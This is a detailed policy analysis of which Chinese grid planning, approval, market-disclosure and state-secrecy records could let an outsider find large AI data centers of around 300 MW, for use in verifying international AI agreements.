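# What China's grid planning records reveal about large new computing loads

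## China's power system and the size of an AI computing load

Data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) have become some of the largest single users of electricity. The biggest AI supercomputers, with more than 100,000 chips, consume as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). To connect such a site, a developer has to apply to the local grid company and build a substation, and engineers have to check that the surrounding lines can carry the load. This process produces documents. In China, state-owned companies plan and run the grid, and there is no public list of large customers waiting for a connection. An outsider, meaning a person or organization that uses only published documents and has no help from Chinese authorities or secret intelligence, has to piece together evidence of a new site from power plans, environmental reports,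 tenders and statistics. The sites of interest are large computing loads, which are data centers, or groups of data centers at one site, that draw 100 megawatts or more.

### Who owns, plans and approves the grid

China had a single State Power Corporation until a 2002 reform split it into generating companies and grid companies. Generation and retail are now open to private investors. Transmission and distribution remain state monopolies, apart from some local distribution networks, as the law firm Zhong Lun explains in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026).

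State Grid supplies most of China, and China Southern Power Grid covers Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. A third, separate company, Inner Mongolia Power, runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia. It is much smaller than the other two, but it matters here because its territory includes Horinger, one of the ten zones that the government's East Data West Computing programme designates for data centers.

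A developer cannot choose its electricity supplier, because the government's rules on supply areas, *供电营业区划分及管理办法*, allow only one in each area. The connection application (baozhuang, 报装), a customer's request for new or larger supply, therefore goes to the company licensed for that area. Within State Grid (国网), the provincial company organises the site survey and design review for customers at 220 kilovolts and above.

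The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning ministry, oversees the grid companies. It writes market rules, sets the price of carrying electricity and approves the largest power projects. The National Energy Administration (NEA), which the NDRC manages, issues licences and supervises the industry from day to day. Provincial energy bureaus do similar work in their own provinces, including overseeing how the grid companies dispatch power.

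The level of government that handles a new line depends largely on the line's voltage. Lines that cross provincial borders, and lines of 500 kilovolts and above within a province, generally have to appear in national power plans. Lines of 110 kilovolts and above (66 in some regions) must appear in the provincial plan. Chambers describes a similar pattern for approvals, in which the NDRC approves cross-provincial lines of 500 kilovolts and above, provincial governments approve lines at those voltages within their borders, and local governments generally approve the rest.

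The NDRC also collects figures on demand. In a tariff notice, it told grid companies to report their load and the capacity that customers have applied for, at each voltage level, by the end of May each year (国家发展改革委, 2023). These figures are totals for each voltage level, so they don't identify individual sites.

### Units and voltages

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and engineers measure large amounts of it in megawatts (MW). Bills and statistics give the total energy used in kilowatt-hours. A site that draws a steady 300 megawatts uses about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. Chinese documents often count power in units of 10,000 kilowatts, so the same site's load may appear as 30万千瓦.

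Substation capacity is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA) rather than megawatts. In an alternating-current system, some of the current does no useful work but still heats the equipment, so a transformer has to be big enough to carry all the current. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to total (or "apparent") power. The Power Supply Business Rules, *供电营业规则*, in force since June 2024, set a minimum power factor of 0.90 at peak hours for high-voltage customers of 100 kilovolt-amperes or more. At that minimum, a 300-megawatt load needs 333 MVA of transformer capacity.

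The substation itself will be larger, because a data center must keep running when a transformer fails. Suppose the developer installs three transformers of 180 MVA each. The transformer capacity, the most apparent power they can carry together, is 540 MVA. The firm capacity, the load the station can still supply with its largest transformer out of service, is 360 MVA, or 324 megawatts at a power factor of 0.90. Someone who knows only the 540 MVA figure can estimate the maximum load but not the actual load. The station might serve 300 megawatts with a spare transformer, considerably more without one, or much less in its first years.

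Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Cooling and electrical losses account for the difference between the two. A site with a PUE of 1.2 and computers that draw 250 megawatts takes 300 megawatts from the grid.

The grid carries this power at several voltages. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so it needs fewer or thinner wires. The table shows the current that 300 megawatts would require at a power factor of 0.90.

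| Voltage | Usual place in the grid | Current for 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kV | Local distribution, smaller businesses | about 19,200 amperes |
| 110 kV | City districts, large factories | about 1,750 amperes |
| 220 kV | Main provincial network, very large customers | about 875 amperes |
| 330 kV | Similar role in the northwest | about 580 amperes |
| 500 kV | Provincial backbone, links between provinces | about 385 amperes |

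A single site drawing several hundred megawatts would need an impractical number of lines at 10 kilovolts. Connecting at 110 kilovolts is possible, but the developer would need several lines, plus more as backup. At 220 kilovolts, one ordinary circuit can carry the load, with a second as backup. A load of this size therefore normally connects at 220 kilovolts, or 330 in the northwest, though 110 is still plausible for sites near 100 megawatts.

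Physics suggests that a large computing load would connect at high voltage, but the Power Supply Business Rules leave the choice of voltage to a comparison of cost, demand and local conditions, which the grid company then discusses with the customer. In Shanghai, customers above 40 MVA generally do connect at 110 kilovolts or higher. Fees can also favor higher voltages. Guangdong Power Grid (广东电网公司) charges customers who want two or more supply circuits 112 yuan per kilovolt-ampere at 10 kilovolts, but only 14 yuan at 220 kilovolts.

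The highest standard supply voltage for customers in the business rules is 220 (330) kilovolts. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Technical guidelines for power supply schemes of users connected to power grid* (2023), also covers voltages only up to that level. A customer supplied at 110 kilovolts or above must design its receiving equipment as a substation.

A 220-kilovolt line that stays within one province falls under the provincial plan and, usually, local approval. So, awkwardly for an outsider, even a very large computing load tends to fall one level below that at which national bodies plan individual lines, unless it forces the grid company to reinforce the 500-kilovolt network behind it.

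### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is still the usual reference point for AI computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It bases this on Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX H100, a server that holds eight of the chips and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. At that maximum, the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 chips would draw 127.5 megawatts.

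The estimate covers everything inside the server, about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip, and leaves out the building's cooling and electrical losses. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would draw roughly 156 megawatts. A 300-megawatt site with the same PUE could power about 190,000 H100s.

Newer chips do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which is why analysts now count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the leading data centers had about 100,000 in mid-2024. Epoch AI's current list has Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and one Microsoft site at 636 megawatts. At the old rate of 1.3 kilowatts each, Colossus 2 would need 1.9 gigawatts for its servers alone. The true figure should be lower because its chips are newer.

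*How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that a 400-megawatt data center could do much less computing with Huawei's hardware than with Nvidia's. An American site could reach nearly 250,000 petaFLOPS on training work, where one petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second. A Chinese site could reach about 226,000 with Nvidia's H200, but only about 130,000 with Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 Huawei chips.

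Real sites will fall short of these theoretical maximums. If the ratio holds, a computing cluster (many AI chips linked at one site to work on the same task) that needs 300 megawatts with H200s would need around 520 with Huawei's system. China's push for domestic chips therefore makes a cluster of a given computing capacity a larger load on the grid.

China's known stock of AI chips would also draw relatively little power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If each one drew as much as an H100, the whole stock would need about 1.7 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.2, or roughly as much as six 300-megawatt sites. Many of the chips must be in smaller data centers, so there were probably few very large sites at the time of that count, and missing even one would matter.

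### Grid data in proposals for verifying AI agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want assurance that the other had no undeclared data center. A hundred megawatts of electricity demand is harder to hide than the chips themselves, which are small and easy to move. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies partly on this difference. The paper describes sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw, and says intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some monitoring of power consumption.

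*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods that a state can use without another state's consent. Wasil and colleagues assume that a government would obtain grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. Analysts could estimate how much computing a site does from the energy that reaches it, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. It also notes that a state could mask a data center's consumption or put the data center inside a power plant.

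Scher and Thiergart include power grid analysis in their list of methods but prefer tracking chips. They worry about distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could replace one site with 100,000, and each would draw only about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. They add that naval reactors already produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could generate the power off the grid. The first objection matters little when the target is a single site of several hundred megawatts, but it means that failing to find such a site would not rule out a large training run.

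In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower use for electricity data. One of their six layers of verification uses sensors such as power meters, inside data centers that inspectors already know about, to check that the chips did no more work than the operator declared. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also deals with known sites. It examines whether a facility's meter can reveal training that the operator wants to hide. Training is harder to detect there than at the chip's own power cables, where Gargiulo and Kulp could tell it from other work with 97 percent accuracy.

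Koopmanschap and Barten are the most specific about the obstacles to finding an unknown site. In their scheme, monitoring power consumption requires the utility's cooperation, while satellite surveillance can be done without anyone's cooperation. A large, flat, round-the-clock load also doesn't prove that a site does AI work. Cryptocurrency mines have the same profile, and the United States alone has 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Factories that run continuously have a similar profile, and China has aluminium smelters in the same size range.

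Planning papers, unlike a meter, can give the customer's name and line of business. An outsider has little else to go on, since espionage, instruments on the grid and a utility's help are out of reach. In the United States, the operator of most of the Texas grid publishes totals for requests to connect large loads, and according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, permitting documents sometimes give a data center's precise address. In China, connection requests stay inside the grid companies, so an outsider has to look for traces of them in other records.

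## How a large connection is approved and which records are public

Suppose a developer wants to draw 300 megawatts at 220 kilovolts through a customer substation (one the electricity user builds and owns) with three 180 MVA transformers. Before the site first draws power, the developer, the grid company and several government offices will write a dozen or more documents about it. The most detailed are closed records, which a grid company or government body holds but does not publish. The public ones come mostly from government offices and cover buildings, lines and substations.

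### The application and the supply offer

The developer applies at the grid company's service office or online. Under the Power Supply Business Rules, a high-voltage customer submits proof of identity, proof of rights to the property, the approval document for the project and a list of electrical equipment. This file would show who is building and where, and the equipment list would show what the electricity is for, since servers and chillers are easy to distinguish from an aluminium smelter's equipment. The grid company keeps the file, but a government office issues the project approval and may have posted its own record of the project.

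Even the grid company may not know who will use the computers. The business rules allow one organization to apply for a whole address and supply electricity to the users there through its own wiring. If the operator of a data center park applies this way, the AI company that rents the halls is not the grid company's customer and need not appear in the application.

The grid company can put an application on hold if it lacks capacity even after moving load to other parts of the network, or if the government restricts that kind of project. China therefore has something like a connection queue. The company tells the applicant about the delay, but the business rules don't require it to publish a list of who is waiting.

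A customer of this size usually also needs a connection study, although the business rules do not mention one. The developer normally hires a design institute to work out which substation would feed the site, whether the lines could still carry the load after a failure, and what the grid company would have to reinforce. The grid company's planners then review the study. It is the most informative document in the process on how the site affects the network, but it stays with the developer and the grid company.

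The grid company responds with a written supply offer (供电方案), which the customer must follow when designing the substation. The company has 10 working days to make the offer for one source of supply and 20 for two, which a large data center would normally want. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why, but only to the customer. In Shanghai, the grid company's own steps for a customer with two high-voltage sources should take no more than 32 working days in total. These limits don't include the time needed to build a substation.

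An offer lasts one year, and the developer must start building the receiving equipment within that time. The company can extend the offer by up to another year. These limits prevent speculators from holding offers indefinitely. Because an offer can lapse, it is weak evidence of a site. Someone who learned of a 300-megawatt offer would still have to check whether construction had begun.

The authorities have a commercial reason to keep applications confidential. In 2024, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission and the NEA's East China office ordered an end to leaks of information about customers' connection projects. Their notice lists leaks alongside overcharging and steering customers toward particular firms, so it seems aimed at contractors who use inside information to win work. The same notice requires power companies to publish their procedures, fees and service standards,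 and a list of licensed contractors. In July 2026, eleven offices followed it with a joint plan to improve electricity service in Shanghai, under a national policy from 2025. Publishing information such as procedures and fees helps companies that want a connection, but does little to show outsiders which companies have applied.

### New substations and government approval

If the nearest 220-kilovolt substation is full, the grid company has to expand it or build another. The new public substation and the developer's own equipment can have separate documents under different names.

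The name that appears in public documents depends largely on who owns the line or substation. Under the business rules, the grid company manages facilities that serve the public or occupy a corridor planned for public lines. A line that serves one customer can stay with that customer, whose ownership then begins with the first pole outside the public substation. Public documents for such a line may therefore name the developer or a little-known subsidiary. Documents for a new public substation will name the grid company, and usually a nearby village or district, but they need not mention that one customer will take most of the power.

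China's regulations on open government information require agencies to publish the results of licensing decisions, so local governments often post their approvals of 220-kilovolt lines and substations online. The approvals typically list the project's location, voltage and main equipment. The local environment bureau also posts an environmental report for public comment. The computing site may need an energy-conservation review, in which the government checks its expected energy use before construction.

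An outsider is more likely to obtain a document about a power line once a government agency has to decide on it. The grid company's technical review of that line is not public, even if it covers the same transformers and route.

### Construction, metering and billing

The developer's design file has 11 parts. It includes a map of the load within the site, the share of the load that must never lose power, how long the rest can tolerate an interruption, the backup supply, and a layout of the substation. An outsider with this file could distinguish a training site from many kinds of factory. Under the business rules, the grid company reviews the design in advance for "important power users", customers for whom an outage would have serious consequences. Other high-voltage customers submit the design when they ask for the final inspection, so the company holds the file in both cases.

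The grid company inspects the finished equipment and, if it passes, must connect the site within three working days. Before supply begins, the company and the customer sign a contract based on the application, the offer and the inspection report. They may also sign a separate dispatch agreement, which sets out how the customer works with the grid's control room.

The company installs its own meters and can read them remotely. It generally collects payment from large users at least three times a month, so its billing staff would notice a 300-megawatt site within weeks of it starting up.

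The billing records would also show how much of the substation is in use, which a public document that gives only the installed capacity does not. Large customers pay a monthly charge based either on their transformer capacity or on their highest demand. Customers don't pay the capacity charge on a spare transformer if they have switched it off and the grid company has sealed it, but they do if it is kept ready for immediate use. The developer with three 180 MVA transformers might therefore pay for 360 MVA or for 540 MVA. A site that fills up slowly can also have transformers sealed for up to two years at a time.

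### What the power market discloses

The 2024 rules on market operation, *电力市场运行基本规则*, require the developer to register with a power exchange before buying electricity directly in the market. The exchange reviews the registration, announces it and files it with the government, according to an NEA official in a report by 环球网. This is one of the few steps at which the electricity customer, rather than a building or a substation, enters a public record.

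How much the record shows depends on the NEA's market disclosure rules, *电力市场信息披露基本规则*, in force since January 2024. They divide information into three levels. 公众 information is available to the general public. 公开 information is available only to market members, although the word ordinarily means "public". Members include generating companies, electricity retailers, registered users, storage operators and grid companies. 特定 information is for particular members.

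| Who can see it | What an electricity user discloses |
|---|---|
| General public | Full name, industry, user category, registration code, legal representative, scope of business, ownership links with other companies in the market |
| Market members | City, supply voltage, transformer capacity applied for, maximum demand, the user's own generation and storage |
| Particular members | Consumption by time of day, metering points, contracts, planned demand, maintenance plans of large users |

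The members-only level contains almost exactly what an outsider would want, because a company in the data business with a 220-kilovolt supply, 540 MVA of transformers and a maximum demand of 300 megawatts would stand out in any city. Many Chinese power companies and large factories can look this up on the disclosure platform, but they must first sign an undertaking that covers confidentiality, and the rules forbid them to leak what they find. Anything a member did share would not come from a published document.

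The public level could still help an outsider find companies to investigate. Chinese company names often include a province or city, and the public record gives each company's industry and registration code. An outsider could search for newly registered data center companies and trace the group behind them through the ownership data, which covers stakes above 25 percent and companies under the same majority shareholder. The resulting list would not show whether a company uses 3 megawatts or 300.

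Some sites will be missing from the register. A customer that stays out of the market can buy through the grid company, which publishes only monthly totals and prices for all such customers together. A site can also register late, since the rules require disclosure once a registration takes effect, which may be long after the local government has approved the substation.

Each year, market members also receive a diagram of the main lines at 500 kilovolts and above, along with figures for new equipment at 220 kilovolts and above. They receive daily data on average flows through important lines and transformers. In markets where prices vary by location, they can see the price at every node, or connection point, of the grid.

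Those markets also give members daily "node allocation factors". These are probably the shares that the market software uses to spread the province's total load across the nodes. If so, they could reveal a new site. In a province with a load of 50,000 megawatts, a new 300-megawatt site would raise one node's share by about 0.6 percentage points. An analyst with access could watch for such jumps without knowing any customer's name. The public cannot see these factors, and the rules require them only in markets with a separate price at each node.

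The provinces write their own detailed versions of the rules. A Gansu draft from November 2025, *甘肃电力现货市场信息披露实施细则*, is still based on the 2024 national rules. Only market members can propose that the exchange disclose more information or disclose it to a wider audience, and the NEA or its local office decides.

Local practice can be more open than the national market disclosure rules require, so a figure that those rules restrict may still be public somewhere. Under the rules, figures for a power plant's actual output go only to particular market members. Yet *2026年2月南通电网调度信息披露* (2026), which the city of Nantong posted on its government website, gives the monthly output of local power plants by name. The Nantong Meiya plant, for example, sent 10.54 million kilowatt-hours to the grid in February. These plants are generators, though, and the national rules for customers give less reason to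 expect similar disclosure.

### What grid companies must publish themselves

A separate set of NEA measures, *供电企业信息公开实施办法*, covers what grid companies tell the public. The measures had a five-year term that may have expired, so an outsider would need to check for a newer version. Article 7 requires companies to publish nine kinds of information. Most of it, such as prices, application procedures, reliability figures and complaint hotlines, is for ordinary customers.

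The most relevant item is spare capacity (可开放容量). Every quarter, companies must update information on how much new load the local distribution network can accept and where capacity is short. Article 7 doesn't specify voltages, but Chinese planners generally use "distribution network" for lines of 110 kilovolts and below. By that definition, a 300-megawatt site connected at 220 kilovolts would fall outside the requirement. A 100-megawatt site at 110 kilovolts might visibly reduce the reported spare capacity, but so could a new industrial park or many smaller customers.

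Article 7 also covers plans for orderly electricity use (有序用电), in which the authorities decide in advance who must cut demand during a shortage. Companies have to publish these plans and the order in which they would disconnect lines. Local plans sometimes list large users by name, with the reduction each must make. A data center could appear in such a list, or among the users the authorities protect from cuts. A plan that gives a customer's name and load would be better evidence of an AI site than most documents about buildings.

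Asking the grid company directly is unlikely to work. Under Article 9 of the NEA's measures, electricity users can request information that directly concerns them, and they must explain the connection, so a researcher who asks about someone else's substation doesn't qualify. The company has seven working days to answer a request, with a possible extension of up to 15. It must give reasons for a refusal and release any harmless parts of a record that it can separate from the rest. The measures also forbid companies to sell the information through intermediaries, which rules out a commercial database built on customer files.

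### What the regulators know

Under the 2024 rules on what power companies report to the government, *电力企业信息报送规定*, regulators don't automatically receive individual connection applications, which they could in principle publish if the companies do not. Companies that supply customers report on their service, prices, costs and safety. Transmission companies report on the structure of the grid and the location of power plants, and dispatch centers report on operations and the balance of supply and demand. The NEA can request any other information, so it could obtain a customer's file.

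The NDRC's annual tariff data doesn't identify customers either. Even the government may therefore have no single national list of large applicants, only the separate files of the grid companies. If China ever agreed to declare its large computing sites, its officials might first have to ask the grid companies for their records.

Companies must send regulators daily reports by noon the next day and monthly reports by the eighth of the following month. They must also connect some of their systems to the regulators' systems to provide data in real time. Under Article 24, the NEA analyses the information it receives and releases information to the public "at a suitable time" (适时), so it chooses what to release and when. Its staff must not disclose any state or trade secrets they learn.

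Under the national program for distribution networks from 2024 to 2027, *配电网高质量发展行动实施方案*, provincial energy departments also had to send the NEA their plans for local grids, including projects and funding, by the end of October 2024. They report progress every year. Some provinces may publish their plans, but sending a plan to the NEA does not make it public.

### State secrets, trade secrets and security

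Article 6 of the NEA's disclosure measures requires grid companies to withhold state secrets and anything else the law forbids them to release. They must also withhold information that could endanger national security, public security, economic security or social stability. Trade secrets are restricted too, but a company can release them if the owner agrees or if secrecy would seriously harm the public interest.

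"State secret" is a formal status under the State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024. It applies to matters of national security and interest that only certain people may know for a certain time. The law covers defense, diplomacy and "economic and social development", which is broad enough to include parts of the power system. It classifies secrets as top secret (绝密), highly secret (机密) or secret (秘密), normally for up to 30, 20 and 10 years respectively.

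The 2025 rules on designating state secrets, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, limit what officials can classify by tying each decision to a list for the relevant sector. The list names each kind of secret and sets its level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. Officials must use the level listed. Article 29 excludes trade secrets, information already lawfully public, and information that the law requires agencies to publish from classification. An ordinary environmental report should therefore stay public, although authorities can exempt individual projects from disclosure on secrecy grounds.

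Outsiders can't necessarily read the lists. The law requires publication only "within the relevant scope" (在有关范围内), and a list can itself be a state secret. The power sector's list does not appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a state secret or whether the grid company had no duty to publish it.

The surveying sector's catalogue of secrets, *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密目录*, is only partly public. Three of its 26 entries (1, 4 and 13) are withheld and contain only the word "omitted" (略). Entry 25, which is readable, could matter for electricity. It makes secret any data that combine the names and attributes of important economic facilities linked to the military or national security with coordinates accurate to 10 meters or better. The entry doesn't mention substations, and most of them have no obvious military link, but a substation that feeds a computing site for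 the armed forces might well count.

A customer's application for an ordinary commercial site is more likely to be a trade secret. The NEA's measures define a trade secret as commercially valuable information that is not publicly known and that its owner has taken steps to keep confidential. An application for an AI data center easily fits this definition, because a competitor would learn a lot from the planned size and opening date. But the secret belongs to the customer, who can choose to disclose it. A developer that wants to impress investors or a local government can announce a 300-megawatt data center in a press release, which is how outsiders have learned about many data centers around the world. Trade secrecy therefore protects the developers that want to stay quiet, whose projects outsiders would most like to find.

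The security ground in Article 6 gives the grid company more discretion. It covers information that "may" cause harm once public, but there is no list of what qualifies, and the company must do its own secrecy review before publishing anything. Government offices have a similar category called "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still have some adverse effect if leaked. An official who is unsure about a load forecast or a substation plan has little reason to risk releasing it.

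Under the 2025 designation rules, a collection of data can also become a state secret because of its scale or precision, even if the separate items are not secret. If the sector's list doesn't cover the case, the organization must protect the data first and then ask the responsible central body to decide. A national map of every customer substation, with owner and capacity, could be treated very differently from an environmental report on one substation, which may be harmless. This is a further reason not to expect such a database from a Chinese agency. An outsider who wants one has to build it from individual documents.

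It also makes sense to save each document when it appears. The State Secrets Law requires website operators to delete material that involves a leak of state secrets if the secrecy or security authorities request it. A missing page might have been deleted under this rule, but pages on Chinese government sites also disappear when a site moves or a comment period ends, so a page's absence alone doesn't show why it was removed.

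### Power lines and substations on public maps

If the documents give only a village name, an outsider might try to find the substation on a map. The rules for public maps, *公开地图内容表示规范*, in force since 2023, prohibit showing military power lines and nuclear power stations, but not ordinary civilian lines or substations. They also prohibit showing the "attributes" of important power facilities, an undefined term that presumably covers voltage and capacity. If so, a map could show a substation but not whether it is large enough for a 300-megawatt customer.

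Horizontal positions on public maps must be no more accurate than 10 meters. This is only a minor obstacle to locating a 220-kilovolt substation with outdoor equipment, which is usually much larger than that. Satellite images on Chinese maps can have a resolution as fine as 0.5 meters, enough to make out large transformers and rows of cooling equipment. The rules also forbid publishers to disguise buildings and other fixed structures in these images. Publishers can't mark sensitive information on the images, but an outsider who has a site's location from an environmental report can find it without a label.

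### Open and closed records for a 300-megawatt site

The table covers the developer's site from the application to normal operation. It uses "usually" because the authorities exempt some projects on secrecy grounds and some local offices publish less than they should.

| Step | Document | Author | Holder | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Application and equipment list | Developer | Grid company | No |
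| Application | Project approval or filing | Government office | Government office, developer, grid company | Often, through the government office |
| Connection study | Study and technical review | Design institute, grid company | Developer, grid company | No |
| Supply offer | Written offer with the supply arrangement | Grid company | Developer, grid company | No |
| New public substation | Entry in a power plan | Energy bureau, grid company | Energy bureau, grid company | Sometimes |
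| Government approval | Approval of lines and substations | Usually local government | Local government, applicant | Usually |
| Government approval | Environmental report | Developer or grid company | Local environment bureau | Usually |
| Construction | Design file and inspection reports | Developer, contractors, grid company | Grid company, developer | No |
| Start of supply | Supply contract and any dispatch agreement | Grid company, developer | Grid company, developer | No |
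| Metering | Meter readings and bills | Grid company | Grid company, developer | No |
| Market registration | Name, industry and ownership links | Developer | Power exchange | Yes, if the developer registers |
| Market registration | City, voltage, transformer capacity and maximum demand | Developer | Power exchange | Market members only |
| Operation | Spare capacity of the distribution network | Grid company | Grid company | Yes, every quarter, but probably not at 220 kilovolts |
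| Operation | Plans for cutting demand in a shortage | Local government, grid company | Local government, grid company | Yes, in varying detail |
| Operation | Reports to regulators | Grid company, dispatch center, power exchange | NEA, provincial government | Only what the NEA releases |

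## National, provincial and grid-company plans

A power plan could give an outsider the earliest sign of a 300-megawatt site, because a new line or substation normally has to be in a plan before a government office approves it. Ren Yuzhi, who heads the NEA's planning department, summed up the principle as "projects follow the plan", according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The most useful entry would give a substation's location, capacity and intended customer. National plans have no such entries for computing sites, but city plans sometimes have entries that are nearly this specific.

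### The national plans for 2026–2030

The NDRC and the NEA issued two relevant plans in mid-2026. The first, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), covers the whole energy system, including coal and oil. It came out on 25 June, according to China Policy's *blueprint for new energy system with over C¥20 tn in investment* (2026). The second, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), covers only the power system. The *China Securities Journal* reported on it in early August, and the government of Quyuan, a district of Yueyang in Hunan, has posted the text on its website.

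The power-system plan has a target for national generating capacity (5,400 gigawatts by 2030) but no forecast of peak demand. It also has targets for being able to cut demand at the peak by more than 100 gigawatts and by more than 5 percent of the maximum load, which together suggest a peak of very roughly 2,000 gigawatts. A 300-megawatt site would be about 0.015 percent of that.

The plan names individual projects, mostly links between regional grids. One box lists ten pairs of provinces where the government intends to build, prepare or study "back-to-back" stations. These stations convert power to direct current and back at a single site so that two separate grids can exchange it. Four of the ten, including Shaanxi–Chongqing and Sichuan–Guizhou, are due to be approved and start construction by 2030. The box does not give the capacity or exact location of any station.

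National planners must have longer lists than this, because they also plan the 500-kilovolt lines within provinces, which the published text leaves out. The text also calls for the early completion of transmission channels "already included" (已纳规) in the previous plan, without naming them. SteelOrbis' *China's NDRC issues 15th Five-Year Plan to build new-type power system* (2026) reports a target of about 15 new ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines. That number isn't in the text either and may come from an official briefing. The detailed lists are probably in annexes or separate documents that the authorities have not released.

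The plan covers computing only as a general task. Task 37 calls for a highly reliable supply to computing facilities and for joint planning of computing and power projects. In a box on microgrids, the plan commits to "a batch" of such joint projects in the national hubs of the East Data West Computing programme. It also encourages wind and solar plants to supply computing facilities over dedicated lines that bypass the public grid. None of these passages gives a site, a number of projects or a load.

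The energy-system plan is slightly more precise about lines. It names both ends of several links between provinces, such as Tiandushan in Ningxia to Baiyin in Gansu. Ningxia contains the Zhongwei hub zone, so a stronger link there might help supply data centers, but the planners list it as a way for neighboring provinces to support each other. For computing, they back the same kind of dedicated line, which Chinese policy calls green power direct connection (绿电直连), and they want to locate large wind and solar bases alongside the computing hubs, but they again give no sites or megawatts.

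The government wants new computing sites close to cheap wind and solar power, so an outsider can use these plans to narrow the search, but only to several provinces.

### Inner Mongolia's provincial plan

A provincial plan should help more, because it has to cover lines down to 110 kilovolts. Inner Mongolia's energy bureau published its plan for 2021–2025, *内蒙古自治区“十四五”电力发展规划*, in early 2022. It names about half a dozen 500-kilovolt routes and usually gives a reason for them. Two new circuits between Gandi'er and Chuanzhang (甘迪尔～川掌), for example, would let more power flow between the Hohhot and Baotou areas. The Horinger hub zone is just south of Hohhot, but the plan doesn't mention the zone or any data centers. The national computing programme was only getting started when the bureau finished the plan, which may explain the omission.

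The plan doesn't name any 220-kilovolt substations either, which is the most serious gap for an outsider looking for a large computing load. As with the national plan, the bureau probably has a fuller project list that it didn't publish.

The only load forecast is for the whole western grid, which the bureau expected to peak at about 47,500 megawatts in 2025. A 300-megawatt site would be 0.6 percent of that, and the forecasts have been wrong by much more. Over the previous five years, electricity use in the region grew by 8.9 percent a year, 2.4 percentage points faster than planned. By 2020, annual use was about 41 billion kilowatt-hours above the plan, roughly what 16 sites drawing a steady 300 megawatts would use. Much of the growth the bureau describes came from chemical and metal plants, so demand above the forecast is not evidence of data centers.

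Inner Mongolia plans to build 12 ultra-high-voltage lines in 2026–2030, according to China Services Info's *Inner Mongolia to build 12 UHV power projects during 2026–30* (2026). Six would carry direct current to other regions, including Beijing and Shanghai. The other six would connect Dalad Banner, Ulaanqab, Bayannuur and Baotou with "major load centers", which the article doesn't name. If the energy bureau keeps to its earlier schedule, its full power plan for the period should appear in early 2027.

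Local plans in hub provinces can at least provide a baseline. An energy planning document from the Shapotou district government (沙坡头区人民政府) in Zhongwei records one 750-kilovolt and five 330-kilovolt substations in the district. If a later edition records more, an outsider would know to look for the new ones.

### Guangzhou's city plan

Guangzhou, a coastal city with a peak load of 21,200 megawatts in 2021, has published far more. In October 2022 the city's industry and information technology bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) released a grid plan, *广州市电网发展规划（2022-2025 年）*, and marked it for "active publication" (主动公开), so people can read it without requesting it. An annex lists 410 projects at 110 kilovolts and above, some of them meant to supply data centers, and gives the district, purpose and rough date of each.

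| Substation | Voltage | District | Data center purpose in the annex | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom IDC (电信IDC) | 220 kV | Conghua | Telecom data center | 2022–2025 |
| Hancun (韩村) | 220 kV | Zengcheng | Data centers and an industrial zone | 2022–2025 |
| Dehuang (德煌) | 110 kV | Nansha | Guangzhou Cloud Valley data center | 2022–2025 |
| Bitan (碧潭) | 110 kV | Zengcheng | Nanxianggu data centers | 2026–2035 |
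| Shenmiao (神庙) | 110 kV | Huangpu | Data center at the Huangpu power plant, and nearby users | 2026–2035 |
| Huangpu Plant A IDC (黄埔A厂IDC) | 110 kV | Huangpu | Cloud computing center at the Huangpu power plant | 2026–2035 |

The list probably isn't complete. Two more 220-kilovolt projects in Huangpu have "Mobile" (移动) and "Unicom" (联通) in their names, presumably after the telecom companies China Mobile and China Unicom, which both run large data centers. The annex gives their purpose only as meeting demand in a new town called Knowledge City, so a search of the plan for "data center" would miss both.

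The annex doesn't give each substation's capacity, so outsiders have to estimate the size of these data centers in other ways. The plan forecasts the load of each of the city's 11 districts for every year to 2025, which helps a little. In Conghua, the planners expected the peak to rise from 510 megawatts in 2021 to 630 in 2025. If those figures are right, they can't have expected the Telecom data center to draw anything like 300 megawatts by then, even though it was getting a 220-kilovolt substation. It might have grown to that size later.

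These district figures are not very reliable, however. One table in the plan gives Huangpu's load in 2021 as 2,992 megawatts and another gives it as 2,690, with no explanation. The 302-megawatt difference is as large as the site an outsider would be looking for.

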